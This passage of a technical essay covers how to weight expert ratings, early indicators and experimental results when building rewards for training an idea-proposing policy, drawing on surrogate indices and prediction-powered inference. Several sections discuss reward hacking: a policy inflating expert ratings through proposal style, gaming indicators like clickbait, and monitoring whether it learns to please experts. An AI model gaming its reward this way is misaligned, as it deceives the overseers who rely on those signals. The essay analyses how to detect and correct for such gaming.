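The 1 in the denominator is the inverse of the variance of merit. It pulls every estimate towards the merit of the average idea, because an unusually high rating is partly luck.

Suppose the prior for an idea's true value has mean 0 and variance 1, one expert's rating has an error variance of 4, and one experiment's result has an error variance of 1. The precisions are 1, 0.25 and 1, which sum to 2.25, so the expert's rating gets a weight of 0.25/2.25 = 0.11 and the experiment's result gets 1/2.25 = 0.44. If the expert rates the idea at 2 and the experiment gives 1, the estimate is 0.67.

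Averaging four experts' ratings reduces the error variance from 4 to 1 if their errors are independent. The average then gets the same weight as the experiment, 0.33. But experts in one field may all overrate the same kind of idea. If they also share an error of variance 1, averaging doesn't reduce it. The four-expert average then has an error variance of 2, and its weight is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the experiment. Adding more experts can't reduce the variance below 1, so their average can never outweigh one experiment.

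*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that sources with dependent errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Here, even an unlimited panel provides only as much information as five experts with the same individual accuracy and independent errors.

A proxy result can reverse the ranking. Suppose the developer has early citations instead of an experiment, with an error variance of 4. Of this, 3 comes from fashions that all the citing authors share, so waiting for more citations wouldn't remove it. The same four experts now get twice the weight of the result:

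| Evidence | Error variance, experts' average | Error variance, result | Weight on experts | Weight on result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, one experiment | 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Four experts, independent errors | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Four experts, shared error | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited experts, shared error | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Four experts, shared error, and early citations | 2 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2 |

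The ratio corresponds to w in the simplest hybrid reward, outcome + w × step score. If every idea has the same kinds of measurement, GRPO's normalisation cancels any common factor, so only this ratio matters.

The rule also fits the mathematics ablations, where limiting the PRM's influence gave better results. If the developer only wants right answers, an answer check has almost no error and should get nearly all the weight. But an answer check is a noisy measure of sound reasoning, so expert judgement should get more weight when that is the goal.

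### Estimating the variances

To set these weights, the developer needs measured results for at least some of the rated ideas, because reviewers can agree through shared error as well as merit. In the shared-error example, two experts' ratings have a covariance of 2 (covariance measures how far two quantities vary together). Half of it comes from merit and half from the error they share, but the developer can't separate the two using the ratings alone. An expert's rating and an experiment's result have a covariance of only 1, because merit is all they have in common.

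The rule would also give better experts more weight, but they are hard to identify beforehand. Gong and colleagues had people judge management pitches, and neither the judges' career stage nor their familiarity with the topic predicted their accuracy.

The errors in expert ratings and citations may also be correlated, since a fashionable topic can attract both reviewers and citing authors. Suppose the experts' whole shared error is also part of the error in citations. The correct weights are then 0.27 for the experts and 0.09 for citations, instead of 0.29 and 0.14. Keeping the old weights only raises the mean squared error from 0.64 to 0.65, but the developer would calculate it as 0.57 and be too confident. Comparing ratings with citations would also make the experts look better than they are, because their shared error would increase the covariance and be mistaken for merit.

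### Results that are late or missing

Research results arrive late, and only for ideas that someone pursued. Suppose a laboratory carries out only the 20% of ideas that the four experts rate highest. In the shared-error example, the correlation between ratings and experimental results falls from 0.41 among all ideas to 0.20 among those carried out. The experts are just as accurate, but the remaining ratings are too similar to explain much of the variation in results. A developer who used this lower correlation to set the weight for expert ratings would set it too low.

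Regressing results on ratings avoids this mistake. Each extra rating point still predicts a third of a point in the result, as it would without the selection. But regression fails if whether a result is missing depends on the result itself. For example, researchers may abandon projects that are going badly, so the results they report look better than those of all projects with the same ratings. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on housing-price data with outcomes missing in this way. All gave biased estimates, even the one that used only measured outcomes. The safest solution is to carry out a random sample of ideas, including some that the experts rated poorly, and record every result.

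### Weights that fail under optimisation

A weight fitted on past ideas may fail because training changes the ideas. Suppose the policy learns to write proposals in a way that adds 3 points to every expert's rating without improving the idea. If the expert rating has a weight of 0.2 and the outcome has a weight of 0.4, the combined score rises by 0.6. A one-point gain in merit, which is a substantial improvement, raises both signals by one point and so earns the same 0.6.

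If half of the policy's proposals use the trick, the trick adds 2.25 to the error variance of the experts' average. The correct weight for the experts then falls from 0.2 to 0.11, but a weight fitted before training stays at 0.2. Reward hacking of experiments would create the same problem. A developer would have to keep refitting the weights on the policy's recent ideas, which requires results for those ideas.

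### Predicting late results from early indicators

When final results take years, a developer can try to predict them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early indicators into one prediction of the final outcome, which they call a surrogate index. The method uses two datasets:

1. In an older dataset with both early indicators and final outcomes, fit a model that predicts the outcomes from the indicators.
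2. In a new experiment with only early indicators, use the model to predict each participant's final outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction for participants who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

In research, the treatment might be a new method of training a policy to propose ideas. Suppose that in past projects, each extra point on a pilot experiment predicted 0.5 more points on the final result, and each extra point in experts' ratings of the pilot predicted another 0.2. If the new method raises the average pilot score by 0.4 and the average rating by 0.5, its predicted effect on final results is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The weight on expert judgement, 0.2, comes from past results instead of assumed variances.

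Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data. They hid the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. With six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records, the index came close to the measured nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was also 35 per cent smaller, because the index leaves out changes in employment unrelated to the early indicators.

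The method requires a fair comparison between treated and untreated participants, and it makes two strong assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early indicators. *Comparability* means that the indicators predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. Researchers can't tell from the two datasets whether these assumptions hold.

Athey and colleagues give an example that resembles reward hacking. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases, but an index fitted on those advertisements would overrate clickbait, which attracts clicks without making anyone want the product. They recommend using several indicators, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website, but this helps only until a policy learns to raise all of them.

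A hidden common cause can also bias the index. A famous laboratory may attract both early citations and lasting influence, so an index could attribute some of that influence to the citations when they didn't cause it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates. Confounding can even produce the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the early indicator but worsens the final outcome.

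Online companies have tested early indicators far more often than research organisations have. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of Netflix data to predict effects at 63 days. The predicted conclusions matched the later measurements about 95 per cent of the time, but the index identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes worth launching. The 95 per cent figure is probably higher because most changes had no clear effect.

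Fitting the index can matter when training a policy. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy trained directly on the first six months' revenue did not detectably outperform existing practice, but after the first month, estimates from the surrogate index closely matched the treatment's effect on 18-month revenue.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts thought effects rarely change sign between the short and long run, except for the effects of changes to content quality. In one experiment, Facebook removed several quality criteria from its ranking, including one against clickbait. The affected users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Research ideas could show the same pattern if a policy learned to produce quick, attractive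 results that later failed to hold up.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Learning good surrogates from experiments requires many long-term ones, and few platforms have enough, even though large platforms run at least 10,000 shorter experiments a year. Developers of research models are likely to have far fewer.

### Correcting many ratings with a few results

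Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Their predictions come from a machine-learning model, but the arithmetic also works for expert ratings. To estimate an average, the developer takes N ideas with ratings only and n ideas with both ratings and results:

estimate = average rating of the N ideas − average of (rating − result) over the n ideas

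Suppose 1,000 ideas have an average rating of 6.5. The developer carries out another 50 from the same source, which have an average rating of 6.3 and an average result of 4.9 on the same scale. The experts overrated these 50 by 1.4 points on average, so the estimated average result for the source is 6.5 − 1.4 = 5.1. Even badly biased ratings don't bias this estimate, provided that both sets are random samples from the same source.

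The 95 per cent confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (rating − result) / n + variance of ratings / N)

Good ratings make the interval narrower, but poor ones can make it wider than the interval from the 50 results alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the ratings a weight, λ:

estimate = average result of the n ideas + λ × (average rating of the N ideas − average rating of the n ideas)

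A λ of 1 gives the original formula and a λ of 0 ignores the ratings. The best value for an average is

λ = covariance of ratings and results / ((1 + n/N) × variance of ratings)

If results have a standard deviation of 2 and ratings one of 1.5, the margins of error in the example are:

| Correlation between ratings and results | Results alone | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±0.55 | ±0.35 | ±0.35 (λ = 1.02) |
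| 0.3 | ±0.55 | ±0.59 | ±0.53 (λ = 0.38) |

The ratings from the four experts with a shared error had a correlation of 0.41 with the experimental results. At that correlation, adding 1,000 ratings to 50 results helps only about as much as adding nine more results, so weakly predictive ratings can't replace many experiments, however cheap the ratings are.

The correction also applies to an average, not to individual ideas. Subtracting 1.4 from every rating in a GRPO group would leave the advantages unchanged, but separate corrections for different kinds of idea can change the ranking. If we treat the scores after execution in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* as results, a single correction would keep the AI ideas ahead of the human ideas, while separate corrections would reverse the order.

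The method may be more useful for monitoring training than for setting each reward. If the experts' average rating of a policy's ideas keeps rising while the corrected estimate stays flat, the policy is probably learning to please the experts without improving its ideas. Each check requires new results, because the policy has changed since it produced the earlier ideas.

A reward model that supplies ratings usually predicts its own training data better than new data, so reusing the results it was trained on for the correction makes its errors look smaller than they are. Song and colleagues found that such reuse produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. The developer could set some results aside for the correction, but this leaves fewer for training the model. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead divide the results into groups and train a separate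 model for each group on all the others. This uses every result for both training and correction, but no model predicts a result it was trained on.
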